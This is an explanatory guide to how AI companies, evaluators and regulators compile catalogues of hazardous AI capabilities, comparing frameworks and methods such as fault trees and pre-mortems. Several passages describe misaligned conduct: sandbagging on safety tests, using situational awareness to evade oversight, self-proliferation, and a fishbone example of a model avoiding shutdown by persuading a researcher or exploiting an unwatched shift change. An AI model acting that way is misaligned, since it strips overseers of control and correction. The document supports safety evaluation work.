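# How to Build a Catalogue of Hazardous AI Capabilities: The Methods and Their Biases

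## What a catalogue of hazardous AI capabilities is

A catalogue of hazardous AI capabilities is a list of things that AI systems can do, or may soon be able to do, that could contribute substantially to severe harm. AI companies, outside evaluators and regulators use such lists to decide what to test for, which safeguards to build and what rules to write. Many of these harms have not yet happened at the scale people fear, so the people making a catalogue cannot compile it by counting past disasters. They have to reason, ask others or guess, and the method they choose affects which capabilities they include.

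### Capability, propensity and threat model

A capability is something an AI system can do when someone uses or prompts it well, whether or not it tends to do it. A system can therefore have a capability that nobody has yet drawn out. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform much better.

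A system's propensity is what it tends to do. A hazardous capability is one that could contribute substantially to severe harm through misuse (a person uses the system for a harmful purpose), misalignment (the system pursues goals its developers did not intend) or accident. A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, the steps that lead to it, and the capabilities each step requires.

The example of a locksmith helps distinguish the terms. Being able to open a front door without its key is a capability. Whether the locksmith would knowingly open a house for someone who does not live there is a matter of propensity, and most never would. Suppose a burglar claims to have lost the keys, gets an honest locksmith to open the door, and empties the house. This is a small threat model, with a culprit, a sequence of steps, and an ability behind each step. The burglar has to lie convincingly,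 the locksmith has to open the lock, and someone has to carry out the stolen goods. Lock-opening is the ability most worth listing, because few burglars can open a good lock, while almost anyone can carry a television.

The locksmith in this story has no bad propensity, and the burglary still happens. This is why catalogues consist mostly of capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Propensities matter when evaluators want to know how likely the harm is. Some lists mix the two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "sandbagging", or underperforming on safety tests, as a combination of capability and propensity.

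Safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have older terms for these ideas. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare them with the AI terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is one that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. They regard "hazardous event" as the counterpart of "threat model". A hazardous capability is closest to a hazard, since its presence on a list does not by itself indicate how probable harm is.

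### The nine entries of 2023

The template for these catalogues was a table in a paper by Shevlane and 20 co-authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They wanted developers to test general-purpose AI models for risks of extreme scale, and suggested markers such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or war between states.

| Entry | What a model with this ability could do |
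|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in hardware, software or data; operate inside a network while evading detection; plant subtle bugs when used as a coding assistant |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, predict a lie's effect on a person, keep track of what to withhold, pass as a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, promote chosen narratives, talk people into acts they would otherwise refuse |
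| Political strategy | Do the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence among many rivals |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons, help to build new ones, or contribute to discoveries that make novel weapons possible |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many interdependent steps and adapt them to obstacles, including in unfamiliar settings |
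| AI development | Build new AI systems, adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks, or make people who do so more productive |
| Situational awareness | Tell training, evaluation and real use apart; know that it is a model, who trained it and where it runs |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of the environment it runs in, earn money, buy computing power and operate many other AI systems |

The entries are of different kinds. "Weapons acquisition" comes close to naming a harm. "Long-horizon planning" is an ordinary managerial skill that becomes dangerous when combined with other abilities, and "situational awareness" is listed because it would help a misaligned system evade human oversight. The paper predicts that the riskiest scenarios will combine several entries. It adds that a model need not have every ability itself, since a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply what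 it lacks. A table of separate entries does not show those combinations, which the paper leaves to further research.

The authors deliberately left out generically useful abilities, such as browsing the internet or understanding text, although they accepted that these are relevant to the same harms. They also excluded structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. They excluded the harm that comes from a model performing an important task incompetently because existing tests of accuracy and robustness suit it better. Generic abilities are hard to exclude consistently, though, and the list includes planning, which is useful for nearly any job.

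The paper describes its table as non-exhaustive. It also acknowledges that it is difficult to anticipate all the plausible pathways to extreme risk, particularly for highly capable models that might find their own creative strategies.

### Who uses such lists

Evaluators use catalogues to decide which tests to build. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, cites the 2023 paper in setting out which dangerous capabilities need assessing, from cyber and biological knowledge to deception and unconstrained autonomy. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk deployments such as small trials. The company's "early warning evaluations" target the specific threats and scenarios behind the capability levels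 on its list, so an ability missing from the list is unlikely to get its own test.

Companies also attach consequences to entries. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which capability levels call for stronger safeguards, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. OpenAI had to apply its framework in August 2026 to Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. At that level, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported more urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment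 throughout training.

In law, the clearest instance is European. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's enforcement of the relevant rules began on 2 August 2026, on the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers who follow the Code must always assess:

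- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose, and must examine propensities as well as capabilities when they do.

### How much the makers explain

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked at the capability thresholds that AI companies had published by December 2024, the levels of ability at which they promised stronger safeguards. He noted that none of the companies had explained the methodology behind its thresholds. He did not fault them for this, because a company that waited for thorough research on each threshold might wait for years while its models improved. He based his own list of six on conversations with company teams, government safety institutes and subject experts, followed by rough estimates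 of damage, and he thought that process was well short of sufficient too.

The frameworks of 2025 and 2026 explain more. OpenAI published five criteria that a capability must meet before the company tracks it closely, and it maintains a threat model for each tracked area. It also listed some "research categories" that do not yet meet the criteria, including autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological weapons. These may be more useful to an outside critic than the criteria themselves, because they show where OpenAI drew the line. The underlying judgement still comes from what OpenAI calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on internal research and, where the company thinks it appropriate, outside advice.

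Google DeepMind staff now identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then define the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them, according to the company's description. Their sources include internal expertise and risk taxonomies, but the company's framework does not reproduce the taxonomies. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

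When Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, the only reason it gave in its public change log was that the new version would better track the threat model of concern (Anthropic, 2026). The company gave much more detail in its August *Risk Report* (2026). For misalignment in high-stakes settings, it set out a threat model with specific pathways and spent about two pages on the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Critics can dispute that claim, which they could not do if the company had published only a threshold.

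So Karnofsky's observation is no longer strictly true. Readers can now learn the rule OpenAI or Google DeepMind uses to admit an entry. It is much harder to learn who proposed the candidates, how long the first list was, or why most of the rejected candidates were dropped. Without that history, an outsider would struggle to rebuild either list.

### Five kinds of bias

An omission is a hazardous capability that the catalogue should contain but does not. A capability left out under a stated and defensible rule is not an omission, though people can disagree about where the line falls. For example, Bengio and colleagues report steep growth in AI "nudification", the making of sexualised images of real people without their consent. The 2023 table has no entry for it, and whether that is an omission depends on whether harm spread across a great many victims counts as extreme. Omissions are hard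 to spot because nothing in the catalogue marks them. Karnofsky suggested, as future work, a formal exercise in which a broad and diverse set of experts would help list and sort all plausible threats.

The opposite fault is over-inclusion, which means listing a capability that would not contribute much to severe harm. This wastes evaluators' time and can push companies into restricting useful abilities. Karnofsky reasoned that AI-assisted fraud might not meet a high threshold for damage, because banks would respond to early incidents by improving detection. He also doubted one of his own entries, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, because developers might use the ability mainly to patch their products. Whether an entry is superfluous can change over time, though, and the case for this one now looks stronger. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities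 found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent, and that disruption is widely expected within months.

Some entries are often more detailed than others. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies the user's level of training, the kind of threat and a baseline of tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind labels its threshold for harmful manipulation "exploratory" and calls the research behind it nascent. Such differences partly reflect how long specialists have worked on a subject and how easily they can measure it. Karnofsky, for example, chose his persuasion entry partly because it could be tested concretely. A reader may therefore mistake a fuller entry for a greater danger.

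Copying from earlier lists is harder to judge, since a good entry deserves reuse. Karnofsky noted that all the major efforts he knew of covered the same four domains or similar ones: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy. The four risks in the European Code are similar. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. Regulation also influences company frameworks. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but in May 2026 it published a separate framework that includes harmful manipulation, written to show how its practices align with the Californian and European rules (OpenAI 2026). Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, two of the 2023 paper's 21 authors, also helped to lead working groups for the European Code. When lists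 agree because their makers read and advised one another, their agreement is much weaker confirmation than agreement among the same number of independent lists.

Framing is the influence a list's makers have on what counts as a harm. Thirteen of those 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties don't make an entry wrong, but a maker's point of view can show in the wording. For example, Google DeepMind's top threshold for automated AI research is a model that could do the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI capabilities, and OpenAI defines its lower threshold by how much a model benefits OpenAI's own researchers.

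According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the European drafters kept fundamental rights off the fixed list of risks, arguing that the businesses that build on a model should be responsible for such harms. Human rights and civil society groups attacked this as a "downgrading". Feakins and colleagues see the same difficulty whenever a regulator reviews a developer's safety argument, because somebody must first decide which hazards the argument should cover.

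The payments example presents that decision on a smaller scale, as a choice of which AI capabilities could cause a week-long failure of electronic payments in a fictional country. The answers name abilities without giving operational detail.

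## Deciding what may enter the list

Suppose a small working group sets out to answer the payments question. One member proposes mass persuasion, because an AI system that convinced enough people their money was unsafe might start a run on the banks. Another proposes large-scale fraud, because banks might suspend transfers to limit the losses. The group decides whether either idea belongs in its catalogue by applying an inclusion test, the stated conditions a candidate must meet to enter or stay on the list. It also has to decide whether to write that test before or after collecting ideas.

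### Test first or candidates first

A group that writes the test for inclusion before seeing the candidates knows what it is looking for and wastes less of its experts' time. It also guards against bias, because people who have already seen the candidates may write the test so that their own specialism qualifies, usually without noticing. Medical researchers register a trial's outcome measures before it begins for much the same reason.

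The drawback is that contributors censor themselves. If the bar is $10 billion in damage, a member who guesses that a harm would cost $2 billion will probably not mention it, so the idea goes unrecorded and nobody can tell them that the guess is too low. In the payments group, a rule that limited the inquiry to cyberattacks would exclude the bank run before anyone had discussed it.

Gathering candidates widely avoids this problem, and a strange candidate can expose a fault in the draft test. But a long list takes a long time to sort, and a group that has to reject most of it may choose whichever rule leaves a list of convenient length.

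Published methods differ on whether the criteria for entry come before the candidates. Google DeepMind describes considering a wide range of risks and then working out which could be significant or severe. According to its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta holds workshops to look for new catastrophic outcomes but admits only those that meet criteria it has already fixed. Karnofsky presents his conditions before his candidates, although he redrafted the entries several times before settling on their wording.

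A sensible compromise is to draft the test early, ask contributors to ignore it while they propose candidates, and record every rejected candidate and the condition it failed. OpenAI's research categories, the areas it studies but does not yet track closely, are a partial record of this kind.

### Three published tests

Karnofsky wrote his test for "tripwires", capabilities that would require a developer to have strong safeguards and, if necessary, to delay its work until it has them. Meta uses its criteria to select catastrophic outcomes, from which it derives the capabilities to test for. OpenAI applies its criteria to areas of capability.

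| Condition | Karnofsky | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | A plausible threat model that adds to the risks society already faces | A causal pathway, with at least one scenario along it that Meta can simulate | A causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables |
| Size of harm | A nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, with no figure | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
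| Testability | A description clear enough to guide the design of a very hard test | No separate condition, but Meta must be able to simulate the scenario | Evaluations that closely track the potential for harm |
| Novelty | No separate condition | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, or with that kind of attacker, without general-purpose AI | Almost the same, with the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline |
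| Speed | No condition | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Almost the same |
| Safeguards | Hard to put in place | No condition | No condition |
| Timing | Might emerge relatively soon | No condition | No condition |

The last two columns resemble each other because Meta's earlier framework partly informed OpenAI's criteria, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. The two companies' wording on novelty and speed is still nearly identical.

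Both companies have changed their lists. Meta's first version covered two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, according to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post written when that version was released. The second version adds loss of control, along with a group of possible catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to investigate before treating them as full entries. OpenAI introduced its five criteria in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It was still applying that framework's thresholds in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the critical level for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI had said it would develop the framework further to suit more capable models.

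### Persuasion and fraud under the three tests

The working group's two candidates get different treatment from each of the three list-makers.

| Candidate | Karnofsky | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Included | Not among the three risk areas | Excluded since April 2025 |
| Large-scale fraud | Excluded | Included, under cybersecurity | In neither the tracked nor the research categories |

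Karnofsky's persuasion entry describes an AI system that dramatically increases the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured by the number of people who change their views or take some action per dollar spent. The entry is quite testable, because researchers already have estimates of what it costs to change a vote through television advertising or canvassing. An expert campaigner could try to beat those figures with AI, and researchers could check the result with a randomised experiment.

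The persuasion entry fits two of his other conditions less well. Karnofsky could not estimate the harm from election manipulation in dollars, so he included persuasion on the judgment that the harm was plausibly large enough. He also accepted that the best response might be to let everybody use AI for persuasion, so that people who break the rules gain no advantage. That would be fairly easy to do, but his test is supposed to select risks that need difficult measures. If developers decided to restrict the ability instead, they would have to stop determined states from stealing the model or getting around its safeguards, which is difficult enough to qualify.

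He left fraud out because he expected banks to adapt after early incidents, partly by using the same kind of AI as the fraudsters. This is a reasonable guess where banks bear the losses themselves, but a weaker one where they don't have to refund customers, because they then have less reason to hurry.

Meta, by contrast, includes among its catastrophic outcomes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through long-running fraud, extortion and scams. The abilities it says could enable this include automatically moving money and automatically managing tens of thousands of false accounts. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where it may see more of this activity than other AI developers do, though it does not give that as its reason.

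Fraud does not obviously meet Meta's own condition on speed. A scammer may groom a victim for weeks, and the national total builds up one victim at a time. Meta could answer that each victim feels the loss at once and seldom gets the money back. By Karnofsky's reasoning, however, society can curb this harm while it is still growing. OpenAI has nearly the same condition but does not list fraud. It has not published a decision on fraud, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found fraud too slow, found the damage below its threshold, or never considered it. The difference between the two lists suggests that a company's judgement in applying a condition matters at least as much as the wording.

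Both companies' frameworks cover persuasive ability indirectly. Meta lists highly targeted phishing as an enabling ability for cyberattacks, and its fraud scenario includes the grooming of victims. OpenAI's research category for long-range autonomy covers successful social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving an attacker access or information, such as a password. Neither framework has an entry for an AI system that changes how a country votes.

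### Persuasion in and out of the company frameworks

The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded it from low to critical. OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping persuasion in April 2025. Persuasion did not meet the framework's specific definition of severe harm, and the company believed that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards that record where a piece of media came from. OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

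Google DeepMind moved in the other direction five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. They said it built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed a new set of evaluations involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

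A study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March is an example of such an evaluation. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to a baseline without AI or to one of two AI conditions, called explicit and non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and looked for effects on behaviour. They studied both how readily a model manipulates (propensity) and how well the manipulation works (efficacy).

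The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework keeps the manipulation threshold and still marks it as exploratory. For each threshold, the company recommends a level of security against theft of the model. It advised against very costly security for manipulation because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Google DeepMind therefore let the speed of the harm influence the strength of the response, whereas OpenAI and Meta exclude slow harms that people can remedy.

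OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also sets a much lower threshold for harm, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

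OpenAI's entry on manipulation, a category it calls exploratory, has no capability tiers, whereas cyber offence has three. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing a model beforehand. This is a serious argument, because an influence operation involves accounts, audiences and repeated messages that a test of the model alone may not capture. Manipulation is still missing from the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI has committed to halt development if a model becomes too dangerous. OpenAI said that this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

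### What each condition favours

Requiring capabilities to be testable favours those that already have benchmarks, or for which researchers could easily build them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to its research list, although few people would call nuclear weapons a minor danger. It cited the physical barriers that a weapon-builder would face, but also the fact that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Within loss of control, Meta similarly concentrates for now on the outcomes whose threat models are more mature and easier to measure.

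Whether a capability can be tested depends partly on effort, though. Google DeepMind paid for experiments on manipulation and now has a way to test for it. A company that lists only what it can already measure has less reason to fund the research that would make other abilities measurable.

Damage thresholds have a different effect, which invented figures for the payments example can illustrate. If the fictional country produces $1.3 trillion of goods and services a year, or about $25 billion a week, and a week without electronic payments halves its output, the damage is about $12.5 billion. That is enough for Karnofsky's lower figure, provided that the chance of it happening is substantial, and it is more than twelve times the $1 billion in OpenAI's compliance framework. But it is far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a capability that could do no worse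 than this would not qualify there unless thousands of people also died or were gravely injured.

In a country with a tenth of the output, the same week of disruption would cost $1.25 billion and would fall below Karnofsky's threshold too, even if each household suffered just as much. A fixed dollar threshold gives more weight to harm in rich countries. A list-maker could correct for this by measuring damage as a share of national income, or by asking whether the same capability could cause the same failure in many countries at once.

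Thresholds also favour sudden events over slow harm. It is easier to date and cost a payments failure than a gradual loss of trust in banks, and OpenAI's compliance framework specifies losses from "a single incident". Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may fail its criteria because they unfold gradually or because people can partly remedy them, and it assigns those harms to other safety processes. Harm without a market price is at a similar disadvantage. Karnofsky gives the example of the theft of records from the US government's personnel office. Its most important effect was arguably the damage to American covert operations in China, which he could not see how to express in dollars.

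Karnofsky's condition on timing favours extrapolation from what people and current systems can do. To keep his list short, he mostly imagined a human expert who could be copied, run at scale and offered to many users. He also assumed that the AI would work through a computer, like a remote employee, so he left out tasks that require physical presence. In the payments example, this method would readily suggest the abilities of a tireless software engineer or a very persuasive caller. It would be less likely to suggest an ability with no human counterpart, such as predicting how thousands of connected payment systems will behave together. Karnofsky did allow for superhuman abilities that he could describe in measurable terms, such as finding software vulnerabilities dramatically faster. Less than two years later, OpenAI judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected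 systems without a person guiding each step. Extrapolation did well in that case, partly because there was already a trend to follow.

The novelty condition can admit old harms such as fraud and propaganda if AI makes them much cheaper to carry out, much larger or possible for a new kind of attacker. It mainly excludes dangers that AI would leave roughly unchanged. Karnofsky's condition on safeguards removes risks that developers could cut to low levels with quick, cheap measures. He assumed that developers would take those measures. A catalogue-maker who is less confident of that would do better to keep the entry and write the remedy beside it.

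### Short lists and orphan risks

Developers can act on a short list, which is a good reply to the charge that their tests leave out too much. OpenAI said it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Meta designed its criteria to produce a framework it could carry out, with decisions based on evidence.

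A single entry can require so much of a company that it could not credibly make the same commitments for fifty capabilities, which supports keeping the list short. While preparing for Astra's possible critical cyber capability, and after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

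The argument is a weaker reason for leaving a capability off every list, because a company can monitor an ability without promising to stop work over it. OpenAI does roughly that with its research categories. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe, with a lighter response. So far these levels cover weapons of mass destruction and a model's capacity for stealth, but not manipulation.

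Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, thinks the risks that companies leave out follow a pattern. His 2026 paper *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, published by Future of Being Human, compares the safety and compliance documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from 2023 to 2026. He identifies four filters that help determine which risks a company includes when it writes its own framework: whether it can measure the risk, whether the harm is severe enough, whether anyone can audit how the company handles it, and how much dealing with it would weaken the company's competitive position. He calls the risks that are left out "orphan risks". To include more of them, he proposes defining risk as a threat to something people value, so that a harm would not have to be measured in deaths or dollars.

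Maynard's main example is OpenAI's treatment of persuasion. He accepts that the company kept responding to the risk after April 2025, but at its own discretion. OpenAI no longer published thresholds for persuasion or committed in advance to particular actions, and outsiders could no longer follow its thinking through a series of dated versions. When manipulation reappeared on the list in May 2026, Maynard saw little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown. The difference was that regulators had begun to influence the list. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

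The evidence is weaker for competitive cost than for measurability and severity, which are written into OpenAI's published criteria. Maynard has to infer the role of competitive cost from what the companies include and omit, and the same pattern would appear if OpenAI sincerely believed that monitoring works better than testing for manipulation. Maynard also discloses that he built the paper on a draft by Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies he compares, and then spent three days rewriting it himself.

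Google DeepMind complicates his argument because its own framework includes manipulation. But the company added the entry in the same year that the European Code named harmful manipulation as a risk that providers must assess. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, has not published a separate compliance framework, and tentatively welcomes the single document. A single document is simpler to follow, but it keeps outsiders from knowing whether Google DeepMind would have listed manipulation without the European rules.

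## Working backward from catastrophic outcomes

The payments group has an inclusion test and now needs candidate capabilities to apply it to. Using the backward method, the group can start with the harm it is worried about, work out what would have to happen first, and repeat that step until it reaches abilities that somebody could test. Google DeepMind's staff draw up their list in much the same way.

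### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Name the outcome, including its size and how long it lasts.
2. Write scenarios, each of which would be enough to cause the outcome.
3. Split each scenario into steps.
4. Ask what ability each step needs.
5. Strike out the abilities that the actor already has without the AI model.

Defining the outcome precisely saves work later. An hour without card payments has many ordinary causes, but a week without them means that something also kept engineers from restoring the service. A scenario for the week-long outage is incomplete if it leaves that out.

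Splitting a scenario into steps mostly requires judging how finely to divide it. A step is about the right size when an evaluator could test the ability it requires and would be reassured if the model failed. "Attack the payment system" is too broad because it only restates the harm, while "read an error message" is too narrow because nearly every model can do it.

What the group can strike out depends on the actor. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates this in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* with a gate at the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The gate's height represents how hard that point is to reach, regardless of how bad the harm would be. The actor climbs towards it on a ladder whose rungs include expertise, money, equipment, access and staff.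 A state starts with many of the rungs, while a novice has only a few. AI can add some of the missing ones, and the remaining gap is the actor's distance to harm.

The same AI ability can therefore matter a lot for one actor and hardly at all for another. Musheno wants evaluators to record the outcome, the actor, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. Musheno also wants them to note which human and physical obstacles remain and whether the ability helps defenders too.

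Two biology studies reported by CSIS illustrate why it is useful to separate the steps. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol involving a virus, compared with people with only the internet. In the other, a trial in which 153 participants did practical laboratory work, researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed a task with several stages. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for today's models. Still, a single step called "help with laboratory biology" would have combined writing protocols, which AI clearly improved, with completing laboratory work, which it apparently did not.

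### Fishbone diagrams

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and recommended the fishbone diagram to AI companies as a simple way to reason backward from a harm. A group can draw the diagram on a whiteboard, with the harm at the head of the fish and a bone for each broad category of cause, such as equipment, people, surroundings, methods, management and money. Along each bone, they ask "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In an example from aviation, the harm is a failed aircraft tyre. One cause on the equipment bone is mismatched tyres, which resulted from someone's decision to replace an old tyre with a newer version.

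For AI, Koessler and Schuett suggest putting a takeover by a misaligned system at the head of the fishbone diagram, or a single hazardous capability such as situational awareness. They also suggest a more modest use, in which evaluators could ask before a test how a model might avoid a shutdown. The diagram would have bones for the model's capabilities, the researchers and the test procedure. The researchers' bone might include the model persuading someone not to switch it off, and the procedure's bone might include a shift change when nobody is watching.

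The choice of categories largely determines what the group finds. Koessler and Schuett expect a fishbone to miss fewer causes than plain brainstorming because the categories prompt people to look where they otherwise wouldn't. But the group will miss causes that belong to a category it left out. Koessler and Schuett also warn that the exercise sometimes only organizes what a group already knew. A further drawback for a catalogue is that a fishbone doesn't distinguish alternative causes from causes that must occur together.

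### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree makes that distinction. It has the harm at the top, and gates connect the harm to its causes. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough, and under an AND gate all of them must occur. Suppose a café cannot sell coffee if the power fails, or if both of its coffee machines are broken:

no coffee = power failure OR (machine 1 broken AND machine 2 broken)

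A cut set is a group of basic events that together guarantee the outcome at the top. It is minimal if removing any one of those events would leave the outcome no longer guaranteed. The café has two minimal cut sets: {power failure} and {machine 1 broken, machine 2 broken}. A power failure plus one broken machine is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal, because the power failure alone is enough.

Engineers use such trees to find elements that several branches share and to calculate how probable the failure is, according to the Safety and Reliability Society. The nuclear industry relies heavily on the calculations, which start from the minimal cut sets. *Can We Trust PSA?*, a study of this kind of probabilistic safety assessment, found that the technique gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. A catalogue-maker can avoid much of this problem by using the tree to find combinations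 of abilities without relying on it for probabilities.

### The payments example as a tree

In this constructed version, the working group writes two scenarios. In the first, an attacker sabotages a system that many banks share. In the second, rumours start a run on the banks, which suspend transfers to slow the outflow of money.

For the sabotage, the attacker needs a way in, either an unknown software flaw or a convincing impersonation of staff. The attacker must also stay unnoticed in the network and follow a plan with many steps, because engineers would soon recover from a simple attack. The bank run requires rumours that people act on, and enough AI agents working together to spread them faster than the banks can reply.

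payments fail = [(finding flaws OR impersonating staff) AND staying unnoticed AND planning] OR [spreading rumours AND coordinating agents]

| Entry | Place in the tree | Who might manage it without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown software flaws | One of two ways in | A state's cyber service |
| Impersonating staff | The other way in | Practised fraudsters |
| Staying unnoticed in a network | Needed for any sabotage | A state's cyber service |
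| Planning over many steps | Needed for any sabotage | Any well-run organisation |
| Spreading rumours that start a bank run | Needed for the run | State propagandists |
| Coordinating many agents | Needed for the run | An organisation with a large staff |

The tree has three minimal cut sets:

- finding flaws, staying unnoticed, planning
- impersonating staff, staying unnoticed, planning
- spreading rumours, coordinating agents

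No single ability is sufficient. Learning that a model could not find unknown flaws would do little to reassure evaluators, because impersonation serves the same purpose. They could rule out all three combinations if they learned that the model could neither stay unnoticed nor coordinate agents, provided the attacker could not get those two abilities elsewhere.

The group keeps all six entries because it is considering the threat from a few people with little money. If it were considering a hostile state, it could remove most of the entries, though that would be a mistake if AI let the state do in a week what used to take a year.

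A full tree would also include events that are not abilities, such as the banks having no working fallback. The harm depends on these events, but nobody can test an AI model for them.

Large-scale fraud, which a member had proposed earlier, is missing from the list. Nobody wrote a scenario in which fraud leads banks to suspend transfers, so the tree has no branch for it.

### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, people suppose that a failure has already happened and work out how it came about. Stephen Casper and his co-authors used this method in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center published in October 2026. They asked how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine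 falsifiable predictions.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper explained that the study defined a "major" event as one causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds. He noted that companies and government institutes are mainly concerned with biological, chemical and cyber risks. So the study took its starting outcomes largely from existing lists and laws, which is practical but unlikely to identify dangers that those lists omit.

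Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) that AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction while giving too little attention to the guns and explosives that terrorists actually use. He mentions conventional attacks that killed 130 and 168 people, well above the Belfer study's threshold. Conventional weapons would have been within the study's scope if Casper and his colleagues had applied that threshold to every type of attack. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* supports part of Brobst's complaint. It finds that speculative worst cases often shape the threats people anticipate, whereas terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt.

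A pre-mortem also identifies bad decisions, which a search for abilities alone would miss. Casper expects the first major event to involve either a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model, whose developer controls all access to it, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. He told the Harvard Gazette that open models fairly reliably stay about six months behind closed ones.

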